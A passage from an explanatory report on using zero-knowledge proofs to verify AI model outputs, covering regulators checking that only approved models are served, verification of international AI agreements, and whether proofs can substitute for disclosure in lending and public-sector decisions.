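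They also compared full proofs with methods that need less computation, such as IMMACULATE, which proves a random sample of replies and uses a hash chain to bind the provider to the rest. They concluded that full zero-knowledge proofs are justified mainly when an auditor requests one, and that the other methods may be enough for continuous monitoring. This fits the costs worked out earlier for the loan case.

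### Checking that only approved models are served

According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests that FlashProve could help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. The regulator would publish a list of approved commitments, and each proof would have to refer to one of them. Enter.co's *FlashProve* notes that the regulator would not need to see the weights or the hardware.

Voting machines show why approval alone is not enough. In many US jurisdictions, authorities must certify voting software before use. Kroll and colleagues report that election officials have often used newer, uncertified versions instead, under pressure to add features or fix bugs. Proofs would have revealed the change. But regulators would also need a quick way to approve urgent fixes, or providers would have to either keep running a model with a known bug or break the law by running an unapproved one.

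Showing that an approved model produced one reply is also much easier than showing that no unapproved model is running anywhere. A company could attach valid proofs to the replies it expects a regulator to check and use another model for the rest. If the law makes replies without a proof invalid, customers can enforce the rule themselves, but this doesn't cover models the company uses internally.

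*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checks on declared uses of AI chips from a search for undeclared ones. A cryptographic proof could help check declared uses. To find undeclared ones, the paper suggests methods such as intercepting the data that passes between chips, measuring a data centre's power use and protecting whistleblowers. If a company's declared work accounts for only 9,000 of its 10,000 chips, inspectors can ask what the other 1,000 are doing. Much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

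*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* also proposes checking that companies deploy only listed models. Its tentative first choice is to re-run a random sample of recorded computations on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative if they mature. That seems sensible at present, given how much computation proofs require.

### Whether proofs excuse secrecy

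Kroll and colleagues see proofs as a way for the public to supervise decisions that must stay partly secret. Courts already work with incomplete information, since they seal juvenile records and restrict the disclosure of classified material. Kroll and colleagues think a lender has a legitimate interest in protecting its formula and must also protect its customers' data. With proofs, a regulator could check that the lender followed the rule it had committed to, without first seizing the formula and having to keep it safe. The case for proofs is stronger for international agreements, because rival states are unlikely to give each other their most valuable models.

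The danger is that an organisation with a duty to disclose its rule will offer a proof instead. R Street Institute's *When it comes to criminal justice AI, we need transparency and accountability* argues that governments, unlike ordinary companies, have constitutional and statutory duties to be transparent. A defendant who learns from a proof that a court applied the same secret formula to everyone still can't argue that the formula is irrational. Real Life's *Odd Numbers* argues more broadly that algorithms alone cannot meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable.

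In the Houston case, the teachers' only surviving claim was that they could not check the calculation of their scores. If SAS had supplied a proof with each score, the district might have answered that claim while keeping the formula secret. Teachers could then have been sure that the calculation was correct, but they would still have had no way to challenge what it measured. The proofs would, however, have protected them against software errors, which disclosing the formula alone would not have done.

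European law would make the substitution harder. The CJEU requires an intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied to a person's data, and a valid proof does not give the applicant one. But a proof could support the bank's explanation. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have been approved with an income above 3,000, it could prove what the committed model recommends at 2,900 and at 3,100.

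Courts would need time to accept such evidence. Kroll and colleagues compare it with DNA testing, whose scientific validity US courts took years to establish, and suggest that judges appoint technical experts. They also propose that lawmakers either require private organisations to use these tools or make those that decline disclose their code and inputs, at least to the courts. Under the second option, a lender that wanted to keep its formula out of court would have to prove that it had followed the formula.
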